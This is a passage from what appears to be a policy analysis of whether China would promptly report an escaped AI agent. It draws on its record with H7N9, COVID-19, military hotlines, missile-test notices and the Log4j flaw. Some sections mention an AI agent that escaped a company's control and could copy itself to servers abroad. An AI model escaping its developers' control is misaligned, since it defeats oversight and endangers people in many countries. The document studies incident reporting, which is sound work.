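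### H7N9: a notification that nobody had to ask for

In March 2013, Chinese laboratories examined samples from three people in Shanghai and Anhui province who had severe pneumonia. By 29 March, the national disease-control centre had identified H7N9, a bird flu virus that nobody had found in humans before. Two of the three patients had died. On 31 March, Beijing notified WHO and announced the cases, and Chinese scientists posted the gene sequences to GISAID, a database that flu researchers around the world use. Laboratories abroad had samples of the virus within about two weeks. Later in April, foreign experts joined a Chinese team to investigate the outbreak in China.

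China's report of H7N9 is the best evidence that a government acting in its own interest will sometimes warn others without outside pressure. WHO had not asked about the cases, no other country had found one, and the virus did not spread easily between people, so Beijing could probably have kept quiet for some time. Reporting the outbreak was also expensive, because cities closed their live poultry markets, shoppers stopped buying chicken, and the industry lost more than $6 billion by official estimates.

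But Beijing had good selfish reasons to report H7N9 anyway. Nearly all the people at risk lived in China. Foreign flu laboratories could help judge whether the virus was adapting to humans, and could start work on vaccines. Nobody was at fault for a virus that came from chickens, and WHO advised other countries against restricting travel or trade. In the terms of the decision model, the harm at home and the value of help were both high, while the foreign consequences of disclosure were mild. Memories of SARS probably helped too, since officials had seen a minister lose his job over a cover-up.

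The legal duty was also clearest for H7N9, because a new flu subtype is on the IHR's list of diseases that must always be reported. Officials had little to debate once the laboratory had its result. The case therefore cannot show what China would have done out of self-interest without the IHR.

The response could also have been faster. The first of the three patients fell ill on 19 February and died on 4 March. Some Chinese internet users asked whether officials had waited for the annual session of the national parliament to end on 17 March. Officials replied that identifying an unknown virus takes time. This is true, and the gap of only two days between identification and notification supports their explanation. The openness did not last. *The New York Times* reported in August 2018 that China had withheld H7N9 samples from the United States for more than a year, during a trade dispute between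 the two countries.

### COVID-19: what WHO and other governments heard

By late December 2019, doctors in Wuhan were treating clusters of patients for a pneumonia they could not explain. On 27 December, Vision Medicals, a private laboratory, had most of the genome of a new SARS-like coronavirus and shared the data with city officials. On 30 December, Wuhan's health commission sent two urgent notices to hospitals. Both leaked online within minutes.

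WHO found out because of those leaks. At 10:16 the next morning, the Chinese financial news service Yicai confirmed that the first notices were genuine. Less than three hours later, ProMED published a translation, which alerted WHO's headquarters in Geneva. Wuhan published its own bulletin on 27 cases at 1:38 p.m., and WHO's office in China noticed it on the city's website. Taiwan's health authorities, who had also seen the news, emailed WHO to ask for details. None of these was a notification from Beijing. WHO's first published chronology did not make this clear, but Medical Xpress (2020) reported that summer that WHO had corrected it to say that its own office, not China, had raised the alert.

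According to WHO's revised timeline (WHO, 2020), its staff asked the Chinese authorities for information on 1 and 2 January, and Chinese officials briefed them on 44 cases on 3 January. Whether this met the rules is debatable. Wuhan had alerted the National Health Commission, China's top health authority, on 31 December. If the time limits ran from then, the 48 hours for assessment and the 24 hours for notification ended on 3 January, and China was just in time. That is the most generous reading, and it ignores that China was responding to WHO's requests. The Congressional Research Service concludes that China may never have notified WHO on its own initiative, as the rules require.

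It is unclear whether China even replied on time. The Congressional Research Service says WHO formally asked for verification on 1 January, which would make the reply about a day late. The Independent Panel dates the formal request to 3 January, which would mean China replied the same day.

Beijing also told Washington privately on 3 January, when Gao Fu, head of the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC), informed his American counterpart, Robert Redfield, about the outbreak. US officials offered on 4, 6 and 27 January to send a team of experts. No such team went in January, though two American government scientists joined a WHO mission in February.

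On the day Gao spoke to Redfield, the National Health Commission secretly ordered laboratories to destroy their samples of the virus or send them to designated institutes, and forbade them to publish anything about it without permission. So the United States learned of the outbreak, but the Chinese laboratories that knew most about its cause were not free to share what they knew.

#### The genome

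Kang found that three state laboratories had fully sequenced the COVID-19 virus by 5 January 2020. The Wuhan Institute of Virology finished on 2 January, the China CDC on 3 January and the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences just after midnight on 5 January. A Shanghai team under the virologist Zhang Yongzhen also sequenced it on 5 January and submitted the result to an American database, where it awaited review. The same day, the team warned the National Health Commission that the virus was probably infectious.

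Beijing did not announce that it had found a new coronavirus until 9 January, the day after *The Wall Street Journal* reported the discovery. On 11 January, Zhang's team published the genome on a website for virologists without waiting for official approval. The three state laboratories then worked overnight and released theirs on 12 January. That day, the authorities temporarily closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification". *Toxic*, a later Associated Press investigation, found that officials in Beijing had closed the laboratory of one scientist who sequenced the virus as early as 6 January.

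The delay in releasing the genome kept Thailand from confirming a case it had already found. On 8 January, airport officers in Thailand stopped a traveller from Wuhan who had a fever. By the next day, the scientist Supaporn Wacharapluesadee had sequenced part of a coronavirus from the woman's sample, but she could not prove it was the Wuhan virus because China had published nothing to compare it with. When Zhang's sequence appeared, it matched the Thai sequence completely, and Thailand told WHO. AP estimates that about 600 people caught the virus in the week when state laboratories had the genome but had not released it, roughly tripling the total number of infections.

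The leadership's interests may explain only part of the delay. Health officials later said that they had wanted four laboratories to check the result and had been trying to keep the work safe. People inside the system said that China CDC researchers wanted to publish first, because the agency based promotions largely on papers in prestigious journals. If so, some of the delay served a few researchers' careers rather than the party's interests.

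#### Praise in public and complaints in private

Throughout January, WHO publicly thanked China for its transparency, but its staff complained in internal meetings about how little information they were getting, according to recordings obtained by AP. Gauden Galea, WHO's representative in China, said Chinese officials were giving WHO information only 15 minutes before it appeared on state television.

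Michael Ryan, who ran WHO's emergency programme, compared the situation with SARS and said it would not have happened in Congo, probably referring to the 2018 Ebola outbreak. Ryan wanted WHO to do its own analysis of China's data. He thought this would protect China, because without an answer on human-to-human spread "other countries will take action accordingly" (recordings quoted in Associated Press, *China delayed releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak*, 2020).

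WHO had publicly rebuked Tanzania four months earlier for giving too few details about a suspected Ebola outbreak. It did not rebuke China, and Kang's sources thought that a confrontation might have ended with WHO getting no information, or even having to leave the country. The penalty for concealment therefore seems to be lighter for a large country that holds information everyone needs, at least while the emergency lasts.

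#### Human-to-human spread

The most damaging delay was in acknowledging that people could catch the virus from each other. In late December, a Wuhan doctor reported that three members of one family had the disease, which suggested that it was spreading between people. Chinese officials nevertheless told WHO that they had no clear evidence of such spread. WHO repeated this on Twitter on 14 January, a few hours after one of its own experts had said that limited spread between people was possible.

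That same day, China's top health official, Ma Xiaowei, held a confidential teleconference with provincial health officials to pass on instructions from Xi Jinping and other leaders. A memo of the meeting, which AP obtained, described the outbreak as the most severe challenge since SARS, said that human-to-human spread was possible and told every locality to prepare for a pandemic. The next day, 15 January, the China CDC began its highest level of emergency response, and the head of its emergency centre told state television that the risk of sustained human-to-human transmission was low.

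On 20 January, the epidemiologist Zhong Nanshan confirmed on television that the virus was spreading between people, and Xi made his first public comments on the outbreak. AP estimated that more than 3,000 people had caught the virus in the preceding week of public silence.

### What the leaders hid and what they did not yet know

Before 13 January, China's leaders may not have known how serious the outbreak was. Police in Wuhan had reprimanded doctors for spreading rumours, and the China CDC recorded no new cases from local officials between 5 and 17 January. Two expert teams from Beijing visited the city and found no clear sign of human-to-human spread, partly because they looked for people with severe pneumonia who had been to one seafood market. Xi later said he had called for measures against the virus at a Politburo Standing Committee meeting on 7 January. He therefore knew there was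 an outbreak, but not necessarily that the virus could spread so easily.

The National Health Commission can less plausibly claim that it didn't know. Zhang's laboratory had warned it on 5 January, and the commission had ordered the other laboratories not to publish. Yuen Kwok-yung, a microbiologist in Shenzhen, confirmed six cases in one family on 12 January and said he told the China CDC at every level, but its internal figures did not include them. Some warnings reached Beijing, and officials there failed to act on them or pass them on.

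The six days from 14 to 20 January are the clearest case of concealment by the leadership itself. Ma was relaying Xi's instructions, and in his memo he stressed social stability ahead of big political meetings in March. But some experts defend the delay. Ray Yip, who once ran the US disease-control agency's office in China, told AP that the leaders "may not have said the right thing, but they were doing the right thing". Benjamin Cowling, an epidemiologist in Hong Kong, warned that officials who raise a false alarm lose the public's trust.

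Those defences concern what Beijing told its own people, though. Fear of panic in Wuhan is a reason to keep quiet on television, but not to withhold Ma's assessment from WHO or Thailand's health ministry. An official did tell visitors from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan on 13 or 14 January that limited spread between people could not be ruled out, but that was a much weaker warning than saying China was preparing for a pandemic.

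A case in Thailand changed officials' minds in Beijing. Within a day of WHO's announcement of the case, Ma was giving instructions in which he cited it as a sign that the situation had changed significantly. The leadership had similarly acted after discoveries by outsiders in February and April 2003. In January 2020, however, it acted within China and did not share its reasoning with the outside world.

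China continued to hold back detailed patient data after 20 January. WHO's emergency committee could not reach a conclusion on 22 January because it had too little information, and it was evenly split the next day. It did not recommend declaring an international emergency until 30 January. The Independent Panel thinks the outbreak probably met the criteria by 22 January, so better data might have led to a declaration a week earlier.

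An earlier alarm might not have achieved much. The Independent Panel calls February 2020 a "lost month", when most governments chose to wait and see even though the emergency had already been declared. This also matters for the self-interest argument, because a warning helps the country that sends it only if others act on it.

China has still not handed over some of the information about where the virus came from. In June 2025, an advisory group of 27 experts reported that most of the available evidence pointed to an animal source, but that they could not rule out a laboratory accident (WHO, 2025). China had not provided hundreds of gene sequences from early patients, details of the animals on sale in Wuhan's markets, or information about work and safety at the city's laboratories. The group also lacked access to American and German intelligence reports, according to Health Policy Watch.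 Three members, one of them Chinese, left their names off the final report, CIDRAP reported. In *COVID's origins*, a 2026 commentary in *Nature*, 23 of the group's original members wrote that the question would stay open until they got the missing data.

### Which lesson did Beijing draw?

The comparison of the three outbreaks below uses dates of first cases from later research. The figure for COVID-19 assumes that the first known patient fell ill on 8 December 2019, as China reported.

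| Outbreak | First known case to first report to WHO | First to alert WHO | Virus identified to genome published |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 87 days | A reader of ProMED | A Canadian laboratory published first |
| H7N9 | 40 days | Beijing | 2 days |
| COVID-19 | 26 days | ProMED, after a leak in Wuhan | 9 days (10 for the state laboratories) |

Counting from the first case, China reported each outbreak faster than the last, mostly because its hospitals and laboratories had improved. The 26-day figure for COVID-19 makes China look more willing to report than it was, since a leak sped up the notification. The last column is a better guide to willingness because it counts from when scientists had already identified the virus. By that measure, China did worse in 2020 than in 2013.

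Chinese leaders might have learned from SARS that concealment hurts them. The virus reached the capital, two senior officials lost their posts and foreign visitors stayed away. China's handling of H7N9 fits this lesson well. Its handling of COVID-19 fits only in part, though the Congressional Research Service judges that China shared information more quickly and fully in 2020 than in 2003.

China's leaders mostly punished officials below them for concealment. In February 2020, the Communist Party removed its secretaries in Hubei province and Wuhan, along with the two leading officials of the provincial health commission. Xi Jinping stayed in office, and so, at the time, did Ma Xiaowei, who headed the National Health Commission. Leaders who can shift punishment onto subordinates have less reason to fear being found out, although provincial officials may learn to report sooner.

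The opposite lesson is that openness brings blame and travel bans. *Covid-19 Prevention, Control and Origins Tracing*, a white paper published by China's State Council Information Office in April 2025, sets out Beijing's grievances. By the paper's account, China began regularly updating WHO and other countries on 3 January 2020, identified the virus on 8 January, briefed WHO on 9 January and submitted the genome on 12 January. The government insists that it shared everything without reservation and fulfilled its duties under the IHR. It complains that, in return, American politicians spoke of a "Chinese virus" and a federal court ordered China in March 2025 to pay Missouri $24.49 billion.

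The dates in the white paper are selective. State laboratories had the full genome three to six days before 8 January, and Zhang had published it the day before China submitted it. The complaint about Missouri also barely supports the argument that openness brings blame, because Missouri's lawsuit accused China of hiding information and hoarding medical supplies. China rejects the judgment and says it will never pay.

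Travel bans are a stronger argument for silence, though silence from Beijing would at most have delayed the ban the United States imposed in 2020. On 30 January, WHO's emergency committee recommended no travel restrictions, but the next day President Trump barred most foreigners who had recently been in mainland China. By then the United States already had cases, and Wuhan had been under lockdown for a week.

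South Africa provides a better test. In November 2021, its scientists quickly reported Omicron, a new variant of the COVID-19 virus, and within days Britain, the European Union and the United States had restricted travel from southern Africa. Nobody could accuse South Africa of concealment, but it suffered anyway. The head of Médecins Sans Frontières had already said in CMAJ, about Ebola, that travel and trade bans "frighten people out of declaring" outbreaks. An official in Beijing arguing against candour could reasonably cite South Africa, and the obvious reply would be H7N9, which led to no such bans.

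China's later conduct fits the second lesson better. When it abandoned its strict COVID-19 controls in December 2022, WHO complained that the official figures understated deaths. Several countries began testing travellers from China. In mid-January 2023, Beijing announced nearly 60,000 deaths in hospitals since early December, far more than it had previously admitted. AP's *Toxic* describes closed laboratories, broken collaborations and Chinese researchers barred from leaving the country, years after the outbreak began.

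China may be applying both lessons, but to different kinds of information. Beijing told WHO about the Wuhan cluster within days, when many people already knew of it, but has resisted questions about its source for years. With H7N9, it could be open about both the outbreak and its source, because the source was poultry and reflected badly on no one. If this pattern holds, Beijing might tell a foreign government that an AI agent had escaped long before it explained how, even though stopping the agent may require knowing how it escaped.

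### How an AI incident would differ

The IHR allow a government up to three days to assess an event and report it. The Independent Panel considers even that too slow for a respiratory virus, and an AI agent can copy itself in minutes. OpenAI needed two and a half hours to end its escaped agent's training job, which is slow for software, though it would be very fast for an epidemic. The 48 hours China took between WHO's first inquiry and the briefing of 3 January would be more than enough time for an agent to spread to servers in dozens of countries.

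Foreigners would also find an AI incident harder to recognise. When a sick traveller turns up in a hospital, any well-equipped laboratory can read the genome of the virus. A runaway agent may look like ordinary hacking. If German investigators seized a server with the agent on it, they could match an open-weight model to the published original. But if the Chinese company had never released the model, they would, like the scientists in Thailand, have nothing to compare it with, and would probably need China's help to prove where it came from. The risk of discovery, which pushed Beijing to act in 2003 and again in January 2020, would then be lower. It might be almost nil for a dangerous ability found inside a laboratory, since there would be no evidence of it abroad.

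Blame would be harder to escape for an AI incident than for H7N9, which nobody designed. The first report would point straight to the Chinese company that designed the agent and set the limits it broke. In this respect an AI accident is more like the suspected laboratory leak in Wuhan, the subject on which China has been least forthcoming.

The biggest difference between these outbreaks and an AI incident may be military. A flu genome helps vaccine makers everywhere but has little military use, so China gave away almost nothing of strategic value when it published H7N9's. A model that can break into hardened networks is valuable to any intelligence service, including China's own, and warning others about it would help them close the security holes it exploits. None of the three outbreaks put Beijing in that position. The closest case was in 2003, when the capital's military hospitals kept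 their SARS patients out of the official count until a retired army surgeon exposed the practice.

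## Crisis lines and advance notices: when China has answered and when it has not

China and the United States have shared emergency telephone lines since 1998, and China sometimes tells other governments before it tests a long-range missile. Both practices involve a military rival, as an AI incident probably would. But they are different kinds of evidence, because Beijing volunteers an advance notice, whereas on a crisis line Washington can call and ask it to talk.

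### The balloon call of February 2023

In late January 2023, a large Chinese balloon drifted into North American airspace. Washington called it a spy balloon. Beijing said it was a civilian weather airship that had blown off course, but only on 3 February, the day after the Pentagon disclosed it. By that account, China had lost control of a craft heading for another country, yet there is no public sign that it warned anyone. If the account was false, Beijing had an intelligence operation to hide. Either way, this early silence is a closer parallel to an AI incident than the better-known refusal that followed.

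On Saturday 4 February, an American fighter shot the balloon down. The Pentagon said in a statement that it immediately asked for a secure call between the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, and his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe (Philstar, *China refused call with Pentagon chief on day of balloon downing*, 2023), but Beijing declined. On Monday Beijing lodged a formal complaint with the US embassy (New Hampshire Public Radio, *The Pentagon says China declined a phone call*, 2023), and on Tuesday the Pentagon made the refusal public. On Thursday the Chinese defence ministry's spokesman, Tan Kefei, said that the attack on a civilian airship "did not create the due atmosphere" for the two militaries to talk (Mo, *China rejects US call for phone talks*, 2023).

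So Beijing was still communicating. It could complain through the embassy within two days, but it would not let its minister take a call that might make relations look normal.

Even a willing minister might have taken days to answer. The Defense Telephone Link, which the United States and China set up in 2008, is for scheduled calls. International Crisis Group's *Risky Competition* (2022) says either side must request a call 48 hours ahead, and the other has 24 hours to reply. The agreement doesn't stop officials from talking sooner, but they seldom have. David Sedney, who negotiated it for the Pentagon, recalls in Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023) that Chinese staff answered test calls and holiday greetings. When the subject was sensitive, they promised to check with their leaders but did not follow up. In March 2009, after Chinese vessels surrounded a US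 surveillance ship, no one answered the phone at first, and the two militaries did not speak until about 24 hours later.

### The collision of 2001 and the cancelled talks of 2022

Shortly after nine in the morning on 1 April 2001, a US Navy EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided about 70 miles off the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot, Wang Wei, was lost. The damaged EP-3 landed at a military airfield on Hainan 26 minutes later with 24 people aboard. Chinese officers therefore knew almost at once that the crew were alive, which Washington badly wanted to know.

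After a Chinese and an American aircraft collided in April 2001, China did not notify the United States, according to Admiral Dennis Blair, the American commander in the Pacific. He said Chinese officials confirmed the crew's safety only after American officials contacted them (Congressional Research Service, *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001*, 2001). The US ambassador, Joseph Prueher, recalled in The Wire China that the foreign ministry was not taking the embassy's calls. He needed almost half a day to find someone there to talk to, partly because it was a Sunday, according to the Los Angeles Times (2001). China's first public statement came about 13 hours after the collision and blamed the Americans.

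Accounts differ on whether the presidents tried to speak. Michael Green, then on the White House staff, says in The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* (2023) that George W. Bush made 12 attempts to reach Jiang Zemin. International Crisis Group found that neither side used the presidential hotline, so if Bush did try, he presumably used another route.

Jiang publicly demanded an apology. China held the crew for 11 days and released them after Washington sent a letter saying it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for landing without permission. Two years earlier, after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, Jiang had left Bill Clinton's request for a call unanswered for a week, and Clinton apologised when they spoke. China saw itself as the injured party in both cases, as it did over the balloon, so none of the three shows how it behaves when it knows it is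 at fault.

In August 2022 the dispute was purely political. Three days after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, Beijing published eight countermeasures. *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022) begins with the cancellation of three military dialogues, including the maritime safety meetings at which the two navies discuss how to avoid collisions. It also suspends cooperation on drugs, crime, illegal migration and climate change. China Daily reported that the defence ministry called the measures a "necessary warning".

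Beijing did not cut the telephone link that August, and after Xi Jinping met Joe Biden in November the two governments said they would resume a range of dialogues. But Beijing had suspended talks on preventing ship collisions and on fentanyl over Pelosi's trip, which had nothing to do with either. It could likewise suspend a line for AI incidents over a dispute about Taiwan or chips, shortly before somebody needed it. Thorbecke cites the refused balloon call as a reason to doubt the new AI incident channel.

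### Why Beijing often stays off the line

Many American officials believe that Beijing treats contact as a political favour, granting it when pleased and withdrawing it when not. Ely Ratner, then an assistant secretary of defence, told the Senate much the same in the week after the balloon came down. International Crisis Group suggests a related explanation, that Chinese officials may think whoever calls first accepts responsibility, so the aggrieved side should wait. China has not always waited. *Thinking Strategically About Sino-American Crisis Management Mechanisms* (Stokes and Cooper, 2020) mentions that the Chinese military once used the link itself to request a call with the head of the US Navy after American operations in the South China Sea.

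Chinese experts argue that hotlines make risky behaviour safer and therefore more common. American ships and planes patrol close to China, while Chinese forces rarely operate near the United States. An American commander who fears a collision and doubts that Beijing will answer a call has reason to keep a distance, and a reliable hotline removes some of that fear. "Don't come, and then it will be safe," one Chinese analyst told International Crisis Group. Li Shangfu, then defence minister, gave foreign navies similar advice in a 2023 speech covered by PBS.

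This argument is more than an excuse. Stokes and Cooper, who are American, accept its logic, which they trace to the strategist Thomas Schelling, and they advise Washington to avoid new arrangements that would embolden Beijing. But the argument depends on one side doing most of the patrolling, whereas companies in both countries run AI agents that could escape, so a warning line would protect both. A Chinese official could still say that the line helps American laboratories keep racing, though that seems a much weaker objection.

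The belief that risk is useful may not apply to AI either. In *How Beijing Approaches Crisis Management*, Hsiao, Cho and Wuthnow discuss Chinese scholars who count shows of force as good crisis management if they stop short of war. Wuthnow warns that civilian scholars may not speak for the generals. Stokes and Cooper observe that Beijing has prioritized crisis management in only one area, direct conventional conflict with the US military, where its leaders doubt they could control the escalation. An escaped AI agent would be out of their control from the start, which is a reason to expect them to be more willing to talk about it than about patrols.

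China sometimes stays silent for more mundane reasons. A senior Chinese officer cannot decide alone to speak to an American, and the request has to go through a separate military office. Until the leadership has settled its position, whoever answers has nothing to say. Victor Cha, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, thinks officers mainly fear reporting bad news to their superiors. Green disagrees, and believes Beijing wants Americans to be "anxious and nervous". Cha's explanation is more worrying for AI, because bad news about an incident may also never reach the leaders.

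People can also fail to mention an accident because they assume the other side knows. In a 2020 simulation described by International Crisis Group, Chinese and American experts had to respond to the downing of a US reconnaissance plane during a Chinese military drill. The organisers told only the Chinese team that it was an accident. The Chinese team assumed the Americans knew this too, so it didn't mention it until they asked. The Americans had taken the silence as a sign that China might have fired on purpose.

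China has sometimes answered calls over the phone link. In the autumn of 2020, talk spread in Beijing of an imminent American attack on Chinese outposts in the Spratly Islands. US defence officials heard about it and used the link to say that no attack was coming, and Chinese officials told them that the information was extremely important. High-level calls rose from two in 2017 to seven in 2020. Chinese experts insist that Beijing would answer in a "real crisis". This episode gives them some support, although the Americans again made the call.

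### Notice of missile tests

On 25 September 2024, China fired an intercontinental ballistic missile from Hainan about 11,500 kilometres into the Pacific, its first such test in international waters since 1980. Kuramitsu (2024), in *China Conducts Rare ICBM Test Over Pacific*, reports that China gave advance notice to the United States, Australia, France and New Zealand. The Pentagon confirmed the notice the same day and welcomed it. Bloomberg Law's *US Hails Early Notice of China ICBM Test to Avoid Miscalculation* (2024) adds that Washington had been pressing for more regular notices.

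Others received less information. According to DW, a Japanese coast guard official told reporters that China had warned of falling "space debris". The warhead came down near the waters of French Polynesia, whose president complained that nobody had informed the territory.

Beijing had little to lose by telling Washington about the launch. American sensors would detect it anyway, and a US aircraft was in position to track the warhead. An unannounced missile with the range to reach most of the United States might have looked like an attack. China also wanted people to notice the test, and its military released photographs. But China often gives no notice of long-range tests towards targets in the west of the country, as Liang (2026) points out in *China Tests Submarine-Launched Missile in Pacific*. This suggests that Beijing gives notice when staying silent would put China in danger.

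China's next Pacific missile test, launched from a submarine, was on 6 July 2026. A US State Department official complained that China had given only a few hours' notice and too little detail, according to AsiaOne's *US criticises China for short notice ahead of missile test* (2026). Frontado (2026) reports in *US says China gave only hours’ warning before Pacific submarine missile launch* that Washington thought this fell short of what other established nuclear powers do. China's defence ministry said the same notice showed its "openness and transparency", according to Global Times' *China's advance notification of submarine missile launch test shows openness, transparency* (2026).

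Advance notice gave other governments time to object, and Japan urged China not to go ahead. China's warnings also revealed a second planned launch, from the Bohai Sea, which China then cancelled. Nobody outside China knows why, but an officer who wanted a quiet test might conclude that shorter notice is better.

China has promised more to Russia. In 2009 the two countries agreed to notify each other of ballistic missile and space launches, and in 2020 they extended the agreement for ten years. Their agreement sets a standard of 24 hours' notice, as does the 1988 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. In August 2026 the United States and 40 other governments asked all relevant countries to give at least 24 hours' notice. China's agreement with Russia shows that it does not object in principle to promising this, but Russia makes the same promise in return and is a neighbour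 China does not expect to fight.

### Satellites, rockets and reactors

In December 2021, China sent the UN secretary-general a note about two near-collisions in space. On 1 July and 21 October that year, its crewed space station had moved to avoid Starlink satellites operated by the American company SpaceX. The note cited the Outer Space Treaty, under which states must report dangers to astronauts, and asked the secretary-general to remind governments that they are responsible for what their companies do in space.

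China was the endangered party, and its note was as much a complaint as a warning. The note arrived five months after the first incident and six weeks after the second. In principle, China could have used a faster route, since China and the United States had set up a direct link between their space-tracking centres in 2015. The United States replied in January 2022 that the satellites had not come close enough to require an emergency warning, and that it knew of no Chinese attempt to make contact. China's foreign ministry said its experts had emailed the American side several times and received no answer.

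China was less forthcoming about a danger from its own rocket. In July 2022, the spent core of a Long March 5B, weighing more than 20 tonnes, made an uncontrolled fall back to Earth. NASA's administrator, Bill Nelson, said China had not shared specific information about its path. China announced afterwards where the debris had come down. Among the space incidents, this is about the closest parallel to a runaway AI agent, because a Chinese machine was out of control and could have hit people in many countries.

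In April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the explosion at Chernobyl until instruments at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which China ratified in 1987.

The treaty's main duty applies when an accident at a civilian or military reactor, or in certain other nuclear activities, releases radioactive material or is likely to. The release must also have crossed a border, or be one that may cross it, in amounts that could matter for another state's safety. The government must then notify the states that may be affected "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, and then any information it has on the cause, the likely course of events, the release, the weather, and the protective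 measures it is taking. It can mark information as confidential. The duty does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, but China and the other four recognised nuclear powers have said they would report those voluntarily.

The convention has no penalties. States may take disputes to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but China opted out of both when it joined. The government of the country where an accident happens is also the first to judge whether a release could matter to other countries. In June 2021, CNN reported that the French company Framatome had warned the US government of an "imminent radiological threat" at the Taishan plant in Guangdong. China said that about five of more than 60,000 fuel rods were damaged and that nothing had leaked. If that was right, China had no duty to notify anyone. The problem came to light through Framatome's request for US permission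 to use American technical help, not through a Chinese notice.

A similar duty for AI agents would be harder to enforce, because radiation sets off instruments in other countries.

### The talks of November 2026

Military contacts between China and the United States had recovered by late 2026. On 2 and 3 November, officials from both countries met in Washington for what China counts as the fourth meeting of their working group on crisis communication. Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), the American account, mentions additional channels and faster ways to communicate. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026), came ten days later in answer to a question. It mentions avoiding misunderstanding and carrying out what the two presidents had agreed, but not the new channels.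 China's delegate was the deputy director of a bureau, so he could discuss procedures but would not decide whether to make a call during an emergency.

Later that month the two navies held their maritime safety meeting in Shanghai, one of the dialogues Beijing had cancelled in 2022. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) also reports that Xi, meeting Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen on 19 November, called for mechanisms to prevent crises and to communicate during them. The three presidents' statement, printed in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but does not promise notice of anything. All of this happened while relations were good. Beijing has usually been willing to talk about crises in such periods, but talking to it during an actual crisis has been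 difficult.

### The conditions that went with notice

China planned the Pacific missile tests, so its leaders could approve the notice in advance. The tests were legal and, in China's view, routine, so China could give notice without admitting fault. Giving notice also benefited China by lowering the risk that Washington would misread a launch. Under its agreement with China, Russia also promises to give notice in return.

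Freedom from blame may be the most important of the three. The Starlink incidents were unplanned, but China reported them, though slowly, because the satellites were American. It had also reported H7N9 bird flu, for which nobody was to blame. The balloon and the falling rocket were Chinese, and Beijing said little or nothing in advance about either. This security record contains no public case in which China volunteered an early warning about an accident that others could blame it for. An escaped AI agent would be an accident of that kind, though the record covers only a handful of cases and would not include successful private warnings.

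If a Chinese company found before release that an open-weight model could break into hardened networks, Beijing might notify other states of the release much as it does of a missile test, perhaps only a few hours ahead. The release would still be a planned event, with a date that officials could approve and no accident to admit.

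## The Log4j flaw and China's rules on reporting software dangers

A Chinese company can warn people abroad about a danger before the Chinese government knows of it. On 24 November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud, part of the technology company Alibaba, emailed the Apache Software Foundation, an American non-profit, about a flaw in its free program Log4j. Alibaba did not tell China's industry ministry, MIIT, until 13 December, and the ministry punished the company nine days later.

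### The email to Apache

Programs use Log4j to record their activity, and developers had built it into thousands of products. An attacker only had to get a program to record a specially written line of text. Log4j would then fetch code from the attacker's computer and run it. The flaw received the highest possible severity score, according to the *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, an American government panel.

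The engineer sent Apache a description, a pointer to the faulty code and a working demonstration. By 29 November, Apache was reviewing a fix on a public website, because it thought secrecy was impractical for such widely used software. On 9 December, the engineer wrote again to say that people were discussing the flaw on WeChat. BoundaryX, a Chinese security company, had posted a partly obscured picture of a working attack. The company may have worked out the flaw from a test version of the fix, though the panel could not confirm this. Apache released the finished fix on 10 December.

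The private warning had given Apache 15 days before the flaw became public. Five days later, the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempted attacks a second. One US government department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks.

### What the ministry objected to

On 22 December, Chinese newspapers reported that MIIT had suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months as a partner in sharing information about cyber threats. The reported reason, according to The Hindu, was that the company had not promptly told the ministry about the flaw. Data Center Dynamics reported that MIIT had learned of it from a third party. Developing Telecoms' *China suspends Alibaba Cloud as cybersecurity partner* includes a broader complaint from sources quoted by China Daily that Alibaba Cloud had not effectively supported the ministry's work on cyber threats.

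So the reported offence was telling the ministry late, and emailing both Apache and MIIT on 24 November would probably have avoided it. But the official account is incomplete. The Cyber Safety Review Board found no public explanation from the Chinese government. An attaché at China's embassy in Washington gave the Board the date of 13 December on MIIT's behalf, but the ministry did not answer the Board's question about a sanction.

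Other companies could have concluded that they should copy the ministry in on such emails, or that warning foreigners was not worth the trouble, especially as regulators had recently fined Alibaba heavily in another matter. The panel feared that researchers would conclude the latter, and there is a little evidence that some did. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a study for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, mentions a foreign company that began to receive far fewer reports of flaws from China. That is one company's experience, and the cause may have been new rules that took effect in September 2021, before Alibaba was punished. Intrinsec's *China* (2024), a security company's study of the rules, is more sceptical that they had much effect.

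### The vulnerability rules of 2021

*Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021), written for clients of a Chinese law firm, explains that a company must report a flaw in its own product to MIIT within two days of learning of it. The rules encourage other people who find flaws to tell the product's maker and the government, but don't require them to.

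On this reading, Alibaba Cloud had a duty to report the Log4j flaw only if its own products contained Log4j, which is likely for a big cloud company. Cary and Del Rosso think the duty is broader and covers flaws in any product a company uses, and Schneier (2021), in *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits*, says anyone in China who finds a flaw must report it. A cautious company would report the flaw regardless of which reading was right.

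The rules also limit what people who find flaws can say abroad. They may not give details of an unpublished flaw to any foreign organisation or person except the product's maker. Apache makes Log4j, so the engineer's email was legal. But the ban would stop a Chinese researcher from privately alerting Germany's cybersecurity agency, or a hospital that used the faulty product. The exception for makers led Schneier, an American security expert, to think the ban "just blocks the cyber-arms trade", which understates its reach.

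Finders must normally wait until the maker has dealt with a flaw before publishing it. If they think they need to publish earlier, they must consult the maker and report to MIIT and the police ministry, which assess the case. During major national events, they need the police ministry's approval to publish at all. A company that breaks the rules for finders faces a small fine, at most 100,000 yuan, but the authorities can also shut down its website or revoke its licence.

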